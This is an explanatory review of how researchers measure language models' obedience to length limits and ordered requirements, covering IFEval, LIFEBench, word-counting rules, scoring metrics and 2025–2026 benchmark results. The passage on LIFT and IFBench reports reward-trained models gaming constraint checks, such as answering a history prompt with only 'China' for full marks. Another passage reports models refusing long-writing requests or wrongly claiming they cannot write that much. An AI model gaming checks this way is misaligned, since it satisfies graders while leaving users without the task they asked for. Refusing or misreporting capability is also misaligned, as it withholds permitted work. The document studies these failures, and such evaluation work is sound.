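# Measuring whether a language model obeys length limits and ordered plans

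## What counts as obeying an output constraint?

A language model is a program that produces text in response to a written request, called a prompt. A prompt often sets requirements for the form or content of the answer, such as staying under 100 words, using German, mentioning certain products, or covering points in a given order. Such a requirement is an output constraint if a reader can tell whether the text meets it without first judging how good the text is. "At most 60 words" is clearly an output constraint, but "Be persuasive" hardly is, because deciding whether a text is persuasive involves judging most of its quality.

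Controllability is the degree to which a model's output changes as instructed, and researchers mostly measure it by how reliably the model meets stated constraints. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual formal definition, in which a verification function V(*y*, *c*) equals 1 if the reply *y* satisfies the constraint *c* and 0 if it doesn't. A reply obeys the whole prompt when V equals 1 for every constraint, regardless of how good the reply is.

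### Obeying and answering well

Suppose a shop uses a model to answer customers and gives it a standing instruction. Each reply must have at most 60 words and must carry out five steps in this order:

- A: apologise
- B: ask for the order number
- C: explain the refund rule
- D: give the deadline
- E: offer a phone line

A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks whether the shop will pay the money back. Most customers would be glad of this reply:

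> You can have a full refund for the cracked kettle. We refund any item that arrives damaged if you tell us within 30 days of delivery, and you don't need to send it back. If you reply with your order number, I can start the refund today, and the money should reach your card in three to five working days. I'm sorry about this! You may want to keep a photo of the crack in case the courier asks for one.

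It is helpful and disobedient. It has 75 words, takes the steps in the order C, D, B, A, and never offers a phone line. The next reply has 32 words and takes all five steps in order:

> We apologise. What is your order number? We refund unopened gift cards. The deadline is 30 days from purchase. You can also call our phone line, which is closed until further notice.

The customer still doesn't know whether the shop refunds broken kettles. Step C as written doesn't specify that the rule must apply to the customer's case, though a strict reader might object that this was surely the intended meaning, and may be right.

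A model can get a perfect score for meeting constraints without doing the task. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained with a reward that depended only on whether its replies met the constraints. When asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911–12 revolution, with no word repeated more than four times, the model replied only "China" and earned full marks. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar reply to a pricing problem about a flower shop, which came with a list of required words and a minimum length of 972 words. The model kept repeating the required words in bold and never addressed the problem. Both models had been trained with rewards for obeying constraints, so these are not typical chatbot replies.

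Some researchers therefore define the two separately. *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts the differences between a better and a worse reply into six categories, and puts breaking an explicit user constraint in a different category from being unhelpful or badly styled. Goldstein and colleagues instead combine them, defining instruction following as satisfying the constraints while still performing the task, which would rule out "China". A published score for "instruction following" can use either definition, and the choice affects what the score measures.

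### Limits, targets, elements and order

The support instruction mixes several kinds of constraint, and they are not equally easy to check or to meet.

A length limit is a bound of at most or at least *n* words. A loose limit may not restrict the model at all. In one published test, the model must say who built the first artificial ice rink in fewer than 487 words, and the sample reply is about a dozen words long. A length target is a request for exactly or nearly *n* words. Replies of 61 and 200 words both miss a target of 60, but the second misses by much more, so evaluators often record how far a reply misses the target as well as whether it does.

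A required element, such as the apology or the phone line, is either in the reply or not, though someone has to decide what counts as an apology. Order is a relation between elements, so it can't be assessed until they have been found, and a missing element makes it awkward to assess. The first reply above, for example, has four steps in the wrong order and is missing the fifth.

A model can be better at including a required element than at meeting a length target. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Controlled Generation Tasks*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the start of a sentence and asked it to continue with an exact number of words, from two to ten, and to end on a given word. It ended on the right word 74% of the time, wrote the right number of words 41% of the time, and did both 36% of the time. The model they tested is now long out of date.

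A constraint can also be treated as the set of replies it permits. Li and colleagues distinguish pairs in which one set contains the other, pairs that partly overlap and pairs that have no replies in common. Every reply of at most 50 words is also a reply of at most 60, so the looser limit contains the tighter one, and a model that always writes 40 words satisfies both without responding to either. No reply satisfies both "exactly 50" and "exactly 60", so a model must change its length to meet each one. Success on a limit is therefore weaker evidence of controllability than success on a range of different targets.

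Users set length limits in words, but models produce text in tokens, which are chunks of characters. A short common word is often a single token, while a longer or rarer one may take several, so the number of tokens in a reply does not determine the number of words. The word count also depends on how a word is defined. A program that splits text at spaces counts "30-day" as one word, while a person might count two.

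### Checkers and model judges

Evaluators have two kinds of automatic grader. A checker is an ordinary program that tests whether an output meets a constraint, for instance by counting words or searching for a phrase. A model judge is a language model that receives the output and the constraint and reports whether the output meets it.

*VerIF* (2025) compared code alone, a model judge alone, and the two together. Code was more accurate on length, format and keyword constraints, the judge was more accurate on style and content, and the combination did best. Later benchmarks divide the checks similarly. In the benchmark of Goldstein and colleagues, code checks the section headings, the language, upper or lower case, and how often a given word or emoji appears. A judge decides whether a section covers the required content and whether a requested table, list or piece of program code is present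 and serves its purpose. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) also uses a judge for semantic and legal constraints, which it scores from 0 to 10.

For the support reply, a program can check the 60-word limit, but a judge has to decide whether each step is present. A program that searches for "sorry" would miss "we regret the damage" and would accept "sorry, no refunds". To check the order, a judge can mark where each step occurs, and a program can compare the resulting sequence with A, B, C, D, E.

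Both graders can make mistakes. A checker applies its rule literally. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes a reply with five sentences of prose and a block of code, which the checker counted as eight sentences because it also split the code at its full stops. Such an error is at least repeatable, and one can find it by reading the checker's source code.

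A judge's errors are harder to see. Goldstein and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators on 305 pairs of a constraint and a reply, of which the humans marked 227 as met and 78 as broken. When the judge received the full prompt and the complete reply, it accepted 292 of the 305. When it received only the relevant passage and the one constraint, its F1 score (a measure that penalises both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, here averaged over met and broken constraints) rose from 0.54 to 0.73, but it still accepted 45 of the 78 replies that the humans had failed. A benchmark that relies on a judge this lenient will tend to overstate how often models obey constraints. *SEQUOR* (2026) guards against this by testing candidate judges separately on replies that satisfy a constraint and on replies that break it, so a judge that accepts everything fails the second test.

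### IFEval and its four accuracy figures

Most automatic checking follows IFEval, a benchmark that Zhou, Lu and colleagues at Google introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). They considered human grading slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and grading by a model only as reliable as that model, so they tested only instructions that a short program can verify.

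The benchmark uses 25 types of instruction. Several concern length, such as "Answer with at least / around / at most {N} words", and others ask for keywords, a number of bullet points, a language, all capitals, a fixed closing phrase, or no commas. To make the 541 prompts, the researchers attached one to three randomly chosen instructions to a basic task. They then used a language model to filter out illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, and to rephrase the rest so that a model couldn't succeed merely by knowing one wording. Finally, they checked and edited the prompts by hand.

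IFEval reports accuracy at two levels. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which the reply meets every constraint. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints met, pooled over all prompts. Suppose the support instruction counts as seven constraints: the word limit, the five steps and their order. The helpful reply meets four of them (steps A to D), so it adds four successes out of seven to the instruction-level figure and counts as a failure at the prompt level.

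Each level has a strict and a loose version. Strict scoring checks the reply as written, so it can fail a reply for trivial reasons, such as asterisks that put a required phrase in bold, or an opening line like "Sure, here it is:". Loose scoring therefore checks eight versions of the reply, one for each combination of keeping or removing the asterisks, the first line and the last line. The reply passes if any version passes.

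| IFEval figure | What it counts | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level strict | prompts with every constraint met | 76.89% | 43.07% |
| Instruction-level strict | single constraints met | 83.57% | 55.76% |
| Prompt-level loose | as above, best of eight versions | 79.30% | 46.95% |
| Instruction-level loose | as above, best of eight versions | 85.37% | 59.11% |

For these two 2023 models, the choice of level changed the score more than the choice between strict and loose scoring. Zhou and colleagues note that loose scoring can pass a reply that breaks a word limit, because the reply may meet the limit once its first line is removed. The strict score is therefore the better measure for length limits. Many researchers still use the benchmark, and some combine its four scores into one. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports their unweighted average, which can't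 be read directly as a share of prompts or instructions.

IFEval soon became too easy. Pyatkin and colleagues noted in July 2025 that even small models, some with only two billion parameters, were scoring above 80%. They built a harder successor, IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types of constraint. Li and colleagues found that one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, followed 71.2% of their held-out IFEval prompts in full, but only 26.5% of those in IFBench. IFBench's constraints are harder as well as unfamiliar, and that difficulty must explain some of the gap. Models have since improved a good deal, and newer benchmarks make the task harder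 in other ways, for example by attaching separate constraints to each section of a long document.

### Being able to, and doing it when asked

A benchmark of this sort records whether a reply met the constraint, but not whether a model that failed was incapable of the right output or just didn't produce it that time. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) separates these two possibilities using ideas from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with how to steer systems such as robots.

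They start from a measurable property of the output, such as its length. A value of that property is reachable from a given conversation opening if some user input leads the model to produce it. The model is controllable, in their narrower sense, over a set of values if it can reach all of them from every opening. They use "calibration" for whether the model produces the value the user asked for. A model that gave an odd number whenever the user wanted an even one, and an even number whenever the user wanted an odd one, would reach both values but get every request wrong.

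In one experiment, they asked three small models for a positive even or odd integer, with five worked examples in the prompt and up to five turns of dialogue. They then computed coverage, the share of possible values that the model could reach from all the openings they sampled. With only two values, coverage can be 0, 0.5 or 1. Qwen3-4B scored 1.00, Gemma3-4B 0.50 and SmolLM3-3B 0.00.

SmolLM3-3B scored zero on coverage even though it gave the right kind of number most of the time, because a value counts only if the model reaches it from every sampled opening. If even numbers never appear from just one opening, "even" is not covered. This makes coverage a harsh measure, but it reveals failures that average accuracy can hide. Cheng and colleagues stress that their guarantees hold only for the inputs and openings an evaluator has chosen. The largest language model they tested had 14 billion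 parameters, so the figures are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

The distinction also matters for larger tests, because whether a model meets a constraint may depend on the phrasing. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) puts the same eight-word requirement in several ways, including "Answer using exactly eight words" and "Do not use more or fewer than eight words". A model could satisfy one version and fail another, even though the task, target and checker were the same. Likewise, a 75-word reply to the owner of the cracked kettle breaks the limit, but it doesn't prove that the model couldn't have said the same thing in 60 words.

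## How is obedience to a length limit scored?

To score a reply against a length limit, an evaluator counts its words, or some other unit, and then converts the count into a score. Whether a reply is judged to be 60 words long can depend on how the words are counted, and the choice of metric can change which of two models ranks as better at writing 60 words.

### What counts as a word

Suppose the shop's model writes this line in a list, with an asterisk as the bullet:

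`* Refunds: we don't charge for no-fault, 30-day returns - just e-mail us.`

Most people would count 11 words. Three counting rules from published work give three other answers:

| Counting rule | Count | Why it isn't 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Split the text at spaces | 13 | the asterisk and the dash count as words |
| Use the NLTK word splitter, then drop punctuation | 12 | "don't" becomes "do" and "n't" |
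| Count runs of letters, digits and apostrophes | 14 | "no-fault", "30-day" and "e-mail" each become two words |

*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* counts words by splitting text at spaces. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) counts them with NLTK, a Python library for processing text. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a benchmark of 10,800 length instructions in English and Chinese, uses a search pattern. According to the paper's description, hyphenated words count as words, but the pattern printed beside it has no hyphen, so it splits "e-mail" in two.

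With a limit of 12 words, the line would pass under NLTK and fail under the other two rules. The choice of splitter matters most when the text is short and the target is exact. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* sets targets of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, so one stray dash can change whether a response passes. The splitter will seldom matter for a 500-word essay with a tolerance of 50 words.

Evaluators also differ in how much of the output they count. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* counts everything visible, including headings, formatting marks and any text around the answer, so an opening "Sure, here it is:" adds four words. Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, prompt the model to write a countdown number before each word, but they delete these numbers before counting. For tasks that involve Python code, their prompt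 also lets a whole line of code count as one word.

Chinese needs a different unit because writers don't put spaces between words. A program that splits at spaces would count 三十天内可以退款。 ("refunds are possible within thirty days") as one word. It has eight characters, but readers could reasonably disagree about how many words it has. LIFEBench therefore counts Chinese characters, adds any English words, and ignores punctuation. Xie and Lee also count characters. This works, but 500 characters and 500 English words are not the same amount of text, so a gap between a model's English and Chinese scores may not come from the language alone. When run in Python, the counting pattern printed in LIFEBench also skips any numeral or English word that touches a Chinese character, because Python's rules put no word boundary between them.

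Counting in tokens avoids disputes over how to count hyphenated words, because a model's tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) gives one definite count. But different model families have different tokenizers, so 300 tokens is not the same amount of text for each. The choice of unit can also change which model looks better. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, asked small models to summarise US government reports at lengths given in tokens, words or sentences. Qwen3-8B came closer to targets of 100 to 400 tokens, missing by 52 tokens on average compared with 109 for LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, but LLaMA came closer to targets of 100 to 400 words, missing by 33 words compared with 61 for Qwen3-8B.

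### Pass rates

The usual metric for an upper limit is the violation rate, the share of replies that exceed the limit. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reports it for 802 general-purpose prompts. Each prompt's limit was the length of the shortest reply that any of three strong models had written without a limit. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit in 49.3% of cases.

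The violation rate suits cases where any excess makes a response unusable, such as a web form that rejects a 61st word. However, it treats 61 words and 600 words alike. A model that usually writes briefly can also score well without following the limit, so it helps to measure how often the model exceeds the same limits when the prompt doesn't mention them. Stating the limit had a much larger effect on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose violation rate fell from 88.6% to 7.0%, than on GPT-4 Turbo, whose rate fell from 77.1% to 49.3%.

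A very short reply meets any upper limit, so if the shop's model answered every customer with "Sorry!", its violation rate would be zero. Similarly, a model can meet a lower limit by padding or repetition.

Some researchers also report mean length, which is a poor guide to whether a model keeps to limits. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote 145 words on average and broke 7.0% of limits. After extra training on prompts with length limits, it averaged 161 words and broke 3.1%. A model can write more on average yet break fewer limits because the limits vary between prompts. Suppose one prompt allows 50 words and another allows 300. Replies of 60 and 100 words average 80 and break the first limit, while replies of 45 and 280 words average about 163 and break neither.

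For a length target, the strictest pass rate is exact match, the share of replies with exactly the required length. It fails a reply of 59 words as completely as a reply of 6. Most users who ask for 60 words would accept 59, so some evaluators allow a tolerance. *Ruler* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has two, a tight one called Precise Match and a loose one called Flexible Match:

| Request | Precise Match accepts | Flexible Match accepts |
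|---|---|---|
| 10 words | up to 20 | up to 20 |
| 30 words | 21 to 40 | 21 to 40 |
| 50 words | 41 to 60 | 41 to 60 |
| 80 words | 71 to 90 | 61 to 100 |
| 150 words | 131 to 170 | 101 to 200 |
| 300 words | 281 to 320 | 201 to 400 |
| 500 words | 451 to 550 | 401 to 600 |
| 700 words | 631 to 770 | 601 to 800 |
| more than 800 words | 801 or more | 801 or more |

These tolerances are uneven. A 20-word reply to a 10-word target still counts as a precise match, but a reply to a 300-word target must come within about 7%. The last row sets only a minimum length. A model's scores at different lengths therefore partly reflect the width of the bands. For the three targets from 150 to 500 words, the same GPT-4 Turbo replies scored 46.5% on Precise Match and 85.1% on Flexible Match.

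Metrics with the same name can also have different tolerances. Xiao and colleagues report a "Precise Match", as Ruler does, but theirs allows an error of 10 words or tokens either way at every length, and requires an exact count when the target is in sentences. At 300 words, their band is half as wide as Ruler's.

A related metric is the share of outputs inside a budget range. It is common in work on reasoning models, which write out intermediate "thinking" before they answer, and where the budget usually applies to the thinking. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, define a metric called Control:

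Control = (number of runs with a minimum ≤ tokens used ≤ a maximum) / (number of runs)

"s1: Simple test-time scaling" scores Control as the share of runs whose thinking stays within set length limits. The paper usually sets only a maximum, so a run with hardly any thinking would pass. Each run covers a whole set of problems, such as the 30 in a mathematics competition, so the total can hide one very long stretch of thinking. The paper's preferred method has perfect Control because a program ends the thinking at the maximum. This caps costs well, but it doesn't show that the model would stop if asked.

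### The size of the miss

Pass rates throw away the distance between the reply and the target. Length deviation keeps it:

LD = (output length − required length) / required length

For a target of 60 words, a 48-word reply has an LD of −12/60 = −20%, and a 72-word reply has an LD of +20%. The sign shows whether a reply is too short or too long, but positive and negative LDs cancel in an average. Zhang and colleagues point out that if a model asked twice for 64 words writes nothing the first time and 128 words the second, its mean LD is zero, the same as if it had obeyed perfectly. Evaluators avoid this by averaging the absolute values or squares of the LDs.

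Two imaginary models show how the resulting metrics differ. A user asks each five times for 60 words. Model P writes 54, 57, 60, 63 and 66 words. Model Q writes 60 words four times and then 78.

| Metric | Calculation | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length | average number of words | 60 | 63.6 |
| Violation rate | share of replies over 60 words | 40% | 20% |
| Exact match | share of replies with exactly 60 words | 20% | 80% |
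| Match within 10 words | share of replies with 50 to 70 words | 100% | 80% |
| Mean length deviation | average LD | 0% | 6% |
| Mean absolute error | average distance from 60 words, ignoring sign | 3.6 words | 3.6 words |
| Mean absolute length deviation | average LD, ignoring sign | 6% | 6% |
| Root mean square error | square root of the average squared LD | 7.1% | 13.4% |

Q is much better on exact match, P is better on root mean square error, and they score the same on mean absolute error. The better choice depends on whether the user prefers many small misses or one large one.

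Mean absolute error is easy to understand because it is in words, but it isn't comparable across targets. An error of 100 words is very large for a 16-word target and trivial for an 8,192-word one. Mean absolute length deviation corrects for this by dividing each error by its target, which gives an LD of 625% in the first case and about 1% in the second. However, a reply can be at most 100% too short but can be too long by any amount, so one very long reply can dominate the average over hundreds of good ones. For example, a 2,000-word answer to a request for 16 words has an LD of 12,400%.

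Exact match can therefore improve while mean deviation gets worse. When Xie and Lee gave OpenAI's o4-mini their countdown prompt, its exact match rate on English passages of up to 1,000 words rose from 41.6% to 51.2%, but its mean absolute length deviation also rose, from 4% to 48%. They read some of the outputs and found that the model sometimes refused or stopped after the first few countdown numbers, so although more replies were exactly right, the failures missed the target by much more.

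Reporting the average error alongside the pass rate can also separate near misses from large ones. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, models told plainly to use exactly *n* words did so 49.5% of the time, with a mean absolute error of 0.71 words. Telling them not to use more or fewer than *n* words lowered the match rate to 39.0% but raised the mean error only to 1.00 word. Telling them to avoid any number of words other than *n* lowered the match rate to 28.9% and raised the mean error to 2.96 words, which is large given that the longest target was 12 words.

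Root mean square error squares each deviation before averaging, so large misses weigh more. It is more useful for detecting occasional large errors, especially alongside the mean, than for measuring variance. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as capturing the variance in length control, but this is only partly right, because a model that was always exactly 20% too long would have a root mean square error of 20% and no variance.

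In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a reasoning model to produce a requested number of tokens. On mathematics problems, its mean error was 3.01% but its root mean square error was 18.44%. After 500 more training steps, the mean error was almost unchanged at 3.15%, but the root mean square error had fallen to 10.04%.

Suppose every output either hit its target or missed by one fixed amount. The earlier figures would then mean that about 1 output in 38 missed by 113%, and the later ones that about 1 in 10 missed by 32%. Real errors vary more, but the extra training must have removed some very large misses, and the mean did not reflect this.

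### LIFEBench's Length Score

Zhang and colleagues convert each reply's LD into a Length Score between 0 and 100, then average the scores, so that errors wouldn't cancel out and one reply of absurd length wouldn't dominate the average.

A reply of exactly the right length should score 100, and the score should fall towards zero as the miss grows, without ever becoming negative. An exponential function does this. If *k* is a positive constant, 100·exp(−*k*·|LD|) equals 100 when LD is zero and shrinks as LD moves away from zero in either direction. The constant *k* sets how fast it shrinks. LIFEBench uses *k* = 5 for replies that are too short and *k* = 2 for replies that are too long, values that Zhang and colleagues say they set empirically. For an exact target this gives:

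- Length Score = 100·exp(5·LD) if LD is negative
- Length Score = 100·exp(−2·LD) otherwise

With the same 60-word target, a reply of 48 words has an LD of −0.2. Multiplying by 5 gives −1, so the score is 100·exp(−1) = 36.8. A reply of 72 words has an LD of +0.2. Multiplying by −2 gives −0.4, so the score is 100·exp(−0.4) = 67.0. Both replies miss by 12 words, but the longer one scores almost twice as much. A reply would have to reach 90 words, 30 over the target, to score as low as the 48-word reply. The score falls to 50 at about 52 words and about 81 words.

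For limits, LIFEBench uses only the half of the formula that penalises a violation, and any reply within the limit scores 100. Under "at most 60 words", the 48-word reply scores 100 and the 72-word reply scores 67.0. Under "at least 60 words", the 48-word reply scores 36.8 and the 72-word reply scores 100.

LIFEBench's appendix gives scores of 22.3 for a reply 50% too long and 0.2 for one 200% too long. Those figures fit a constant of 3, but the stated constant is 2, which gives 36.8 and 1.8. Anyone who wants to reproduce the scores is better off recalculating them.

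Zhang and colleagues justify the asymmetry on the grounds that a user can delete extra text but has to write missing text. This makes sense for an essay or a draft report, where cutting 12 words takes a minute, but it is much less convincing for the shop. If the chat window cuts off every reply at 60 words, the 72-word reply loses its last 12 words, which probably include the phone line, while the 48-word reply arrives whole. The exact-target formula still scores the 72-word reply higher, so it would be the wrong choice for scoring a hard limit.

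The "at most" formula ranks these two replies correctly but is lenient about violations. Under a limit of 60 words, a reply of 61 words scores 96.7, and a model that wrote 63 words every time would average 90.5 with a violation rate of 100%. The two metrics can also rank models differently. Under the same limit, model P from the table above has a Length Score of 94.5 and model Q has 91.0, although P breaks the limit twice as often. When going over makes a reply unusable, the violation rate is the better metric. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* counts an over-long answer as an automatic loss when it compares models.

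A one-word reply scores 100 under "at most", a weakness of any upper limit. This inflates scores most when the limit is large. At 8,192 words, GPT-4o scored 100 under "at most" and 1.6 when told to write exactly that many. Its replies missed the exact target by 86% on average, so it met the upper limit largely because it didn't write texts that long.

Capping the penalty for a bad miss keeps extreme replies from distorting the average, but it also makes them hard to see. One model in the benchmark, Suri-I-ORPO, had a mean deviation of 1,838% on limits of 16 words and still had a Length Score of 53.6. Zhang and colleagues report LD next to the score, which reveals such cases. The LD figures in their main results are averages of absolute values, so they show how large the misses were but not whether the replies were too long or too short.

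A Length Score gives partial credit for near misses, so a model that overshot every target by 14% would score about 76 without meeting any of them. At least one later paper, *LARFT* (2026), incorrectly describes the score as the percentage of replies within an acceptable deviation from the target. *LARFT* also reports results on a second benchmark, which has its own "Length Score" with a different formula.

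This score depends on the unit of length as much as any other does. *Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of LIFEBench that measures length in tokens. On this version, GPT-4o scores 77.9 for upper limits and 98.5 for lower limits, compared with 97.0 and 72.6 on the original. One likely reason is that English text usually has more tokens than words, so a model that writes roughly *n* words when asked for *n* tokens will go over, which would hurt it on upper limits and help it on lower ones. The two versions may differ in other ways too, and their scores aren't comparable.

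## How well do models keep to length limits, and why do they miss?

In 2025, most language models kept to upper limits on length but missed exact targets, especially targets of thousands of words. In a test from October 2026, some leading models never exceeded a limit of 3,000 words, while others almost always did. The best-supported explanation is that models miscount their own text. Giving them a correct count makes them much more accurate, though miscounting probably doesn't explain every miss.

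### Exact targets and upper limits in 2025

LIFEBench, from May 2025, was the broadest test of its time. Zhang and colleagues gave 26 models 10,800 instructions, which combined 360 tasks with ten lengths, doubling from 16 words to 8,192, and three wordings: "equal to", "at most" and "at least". The tasks covered answering questions, summarising documents, reasoning through problems and creative writing.

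On exact targets, 23 of the models had an average Length Score below 60 out of 100. The exceptions were o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, with 75.4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode, with 61.3, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 60.0. Even these three did badly at some lengths:

| Length Score on exact targets | 16 words | 128 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96.7 | 81.8 | 77.8 | 66.9 | 16.7 |
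| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 58.0 | 77.4 | 58.1 | 46.7 | 36.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9 | 72.8 | 37.0 | 54.3 | 39.4 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 47.0 | 55.4 | 32.8 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| LongWriter-Llama3.1-8B | 21.1 | 42.7 | 20.5 | 31.2 | 26.1 |

On average, o3-mini missed the requested length by 1% at 16 words, 8% at 1,024 and 66% at 8,192. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse at 16 words than at 128. Its average miss at 16 words was 131%, so some of its replies must have been more than twice as long as requested.

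Models did much better on maximum lengths, where 19 of the 26 averaged above 90. They mostly went over at the shortest limits. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, scored 52.8 when the limit was 16 words and 99.9 when it was 1,024. Minimum lengths showed the opposite pattern. 23 models scored above 90 at lengths up to 512 words, but most fell sharply somewhere above 1,000. A model that wrote a few hundred words regardless of the instruction would produce both patterns.

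The length of the input also matters. Nineteen of the models did worst on summaries, whose source texts ran to 10,000 words or more. To test whether long inputs were the cause, Zhang and colleagues cut some of the source texts to different lengths and asked the models to continue them. For 21 models, the Length Score fell markedly as the input grew.

### Requests for very long texts

A model that falls far short of 8,192 words may be unable to write that much, or may be able to but not do it. Zhang and colleagues asked each model for at least 32,768 words, or for about as many as its company's published maximum output length allowed if that was lower. Only seven of the 26 models reached the requested length in the longest tenth of their outputs, and only two in the longest quarter. Apart from Gemini 2.0 Flash and some Qwen models, the models that fell short stopped well before their published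 maximum, so that limit was rarely why they fell short.

Some outputs ended early, and in others the model refused the task or wrongly said it couldn't write so much. Such responses became much more common when the requested length passed 4,096 words, and at 8,192 words they made up more than 10% of outputs on average. Zhang and colleagues also found refusals in a base model, one that has only learned to predict text, so safety training, which teaches models to refuse some requests, doesn't explain all of the refusals.

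How closely o3-mini met a length target depended heavily on the wording of the request. It missed by 66% on average when told to write exactly 8,192 words, but fell short by only 12% when told to write at least 8,192. It could evidently write texts of about that length, but often didn't when asked for exactly that many words.

Training on long texts helps models meet long length targets but hurts them on short ones. LongWriter-Llama3.1-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to write at length, scored 22 points higher than the standard version on the 8,192-word target and 26 points lower on the 16-word one. The training seems to have shifted the model's usual output length more than it improved the model's control over length.

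### A 3,000-word cap in October 2026

The models in LIFEBench are now well out of date. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested how well twenty much newer models analyse a military planning problem. Each model received a packet of ten to twelve invented documents and had to write a brief with twelve required parts. The prompt limited the brief to 3,000 words and said that anything beyond that would be discarded before grading.

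The researchers didn't design this study to test control of length. It has one cap, one kind of document and no exact targets, and part of the cap's purpose was to stop longer briefs from earning higher scores. However, they recorded the length of every brief before cutting it, which shows how often each model broke the limit. This table gives half of the models:

| Model | Mean words | Shortest to longest | Briefs over 3,000 words |
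|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,333 | 2,146 to 2,504 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,090 | 1,638 to 2,569 | 0 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2,034 | 1,482 to 2,668 | 0 of 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,819 | 2,247 to 3,576 | 10 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3,034 | 2,503 to 3,517 | 17 of 30 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 3,315 | 2,703 to 4,429 | 23 of 30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2,811 | 101 to 3,798 | 39 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,654 | 2,846 to 7,069 | 27 of 30 |
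| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 4,569 | 2,781 to 7,610 | 29 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5,239 | 4,326 to 6,940 | 30 of 30 |

Across all twenty models, 289 of 660 briefs (44%) were too long. Seven models never broke the cap. With only 30 or 50 briefs per model, small differences between models mean little, but the gap between models that never broke the cap and those that always did is far too large to be chance.

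A model's general ability is a poor predictor of whether it keeps to a length limit. Muse Spark 1.3 wrote the highest-scoring briefs in the study but exceeded the limit in most of them. Claude Sonnet 5 never exceeded it, while the stronger Claude Opus 5 exceeded it 27 times out of 30.

Claude Fable 5.1's briefs have a mean length below the 3,000-word cap, even though 39 of the 50 exceeded it. This is partly because a content filter cut off nine briefs, and the shortest brief has 101 words. If all nine ended below the cap, the model exceeded it in 39 of the 41 briefs it finished.

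Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also ran every model without the cap. GPT-6 Astra then averaged 7,084 words, so stating the cap cut its briefs by two thirds, which is strong evidence that it responds to such a limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B never broke the cap, but each averaged fewer than 1,800 words even without it, so their compliance is weak evidence that they can control length. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote more when the prompt mentioned 3,000 words, so the limit may have worked partly as a target.

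These results look worse than those for upper limits in LIFEBench, where nearly every model scored above 95 at 2,048 and 4,096 words. The difference doesn't show that models have become less obedient. GPT-4o seldom wrote texts long enough to break such a limit, whereas several of the 2026 models easily write 6,000 words when no limit is set, so the same limit is now harder to keep. The tasks also differ, because the MA-Bench prompt calls for a thorough brief with exact names, dates and figures and a source for each finding, which takes space.

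Removing the cap raised the scores of eighteen of the twenty models, and the average gain was 0.098. A brief scores 1 if it meets every requirement on an expert checklist and makes none of the listed mistakes. Claude Opus 5 rose from 0.514 to 0.699 and from third place to first. Some of its gain may have come from grading text that the cap had previously cut off. GPT-6 Astra never reached the cap, so lost text can't explain its rise from 0.485 to 0.562. It had more relevant material than it included in its capped briefs.

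Scores also followed length much more closely without the cap. The rank correlation between a model's average length and its score was 0.26 with the cap and 0.70 without it, where 1 means that length and score put the models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The ranking of the models hardly changed, though, so the cap mainly reduced the advantage of writing more.

### Losing count

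To stop at 60 words, a writer needs to know roughly how many words they have written. People can check the counter in a text editor, but a model writing a reply in one go has to estimate. Zhang and colleagues tested these estimates by asking models to add a word count to the end of each text. In the examples they show, the models wrote too much for short targets and reported fewer words than they had written, while for long targets they wrote too little and reported more. In both cases, the reported count was closer to the target than the actual count was. One model, GLM-4-9B-Chat, reported the requested number even when its text missed the target, so its reports can't have come from counting.

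Xiao and colleagues tested counting separately from writing. They collected 1,000 summaries from three small models and asked each model to estimate the length of the summaries it had written. The errors grew steadily with the length of the text. Models that estimated more accurately also tended to write closer to the target. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, which keeps to word targets better than token targets, also counted words more accurately than tokens. This fits the idea that poor counting causes poor length control, although another factor, such as better general training, could produce the same correlation.

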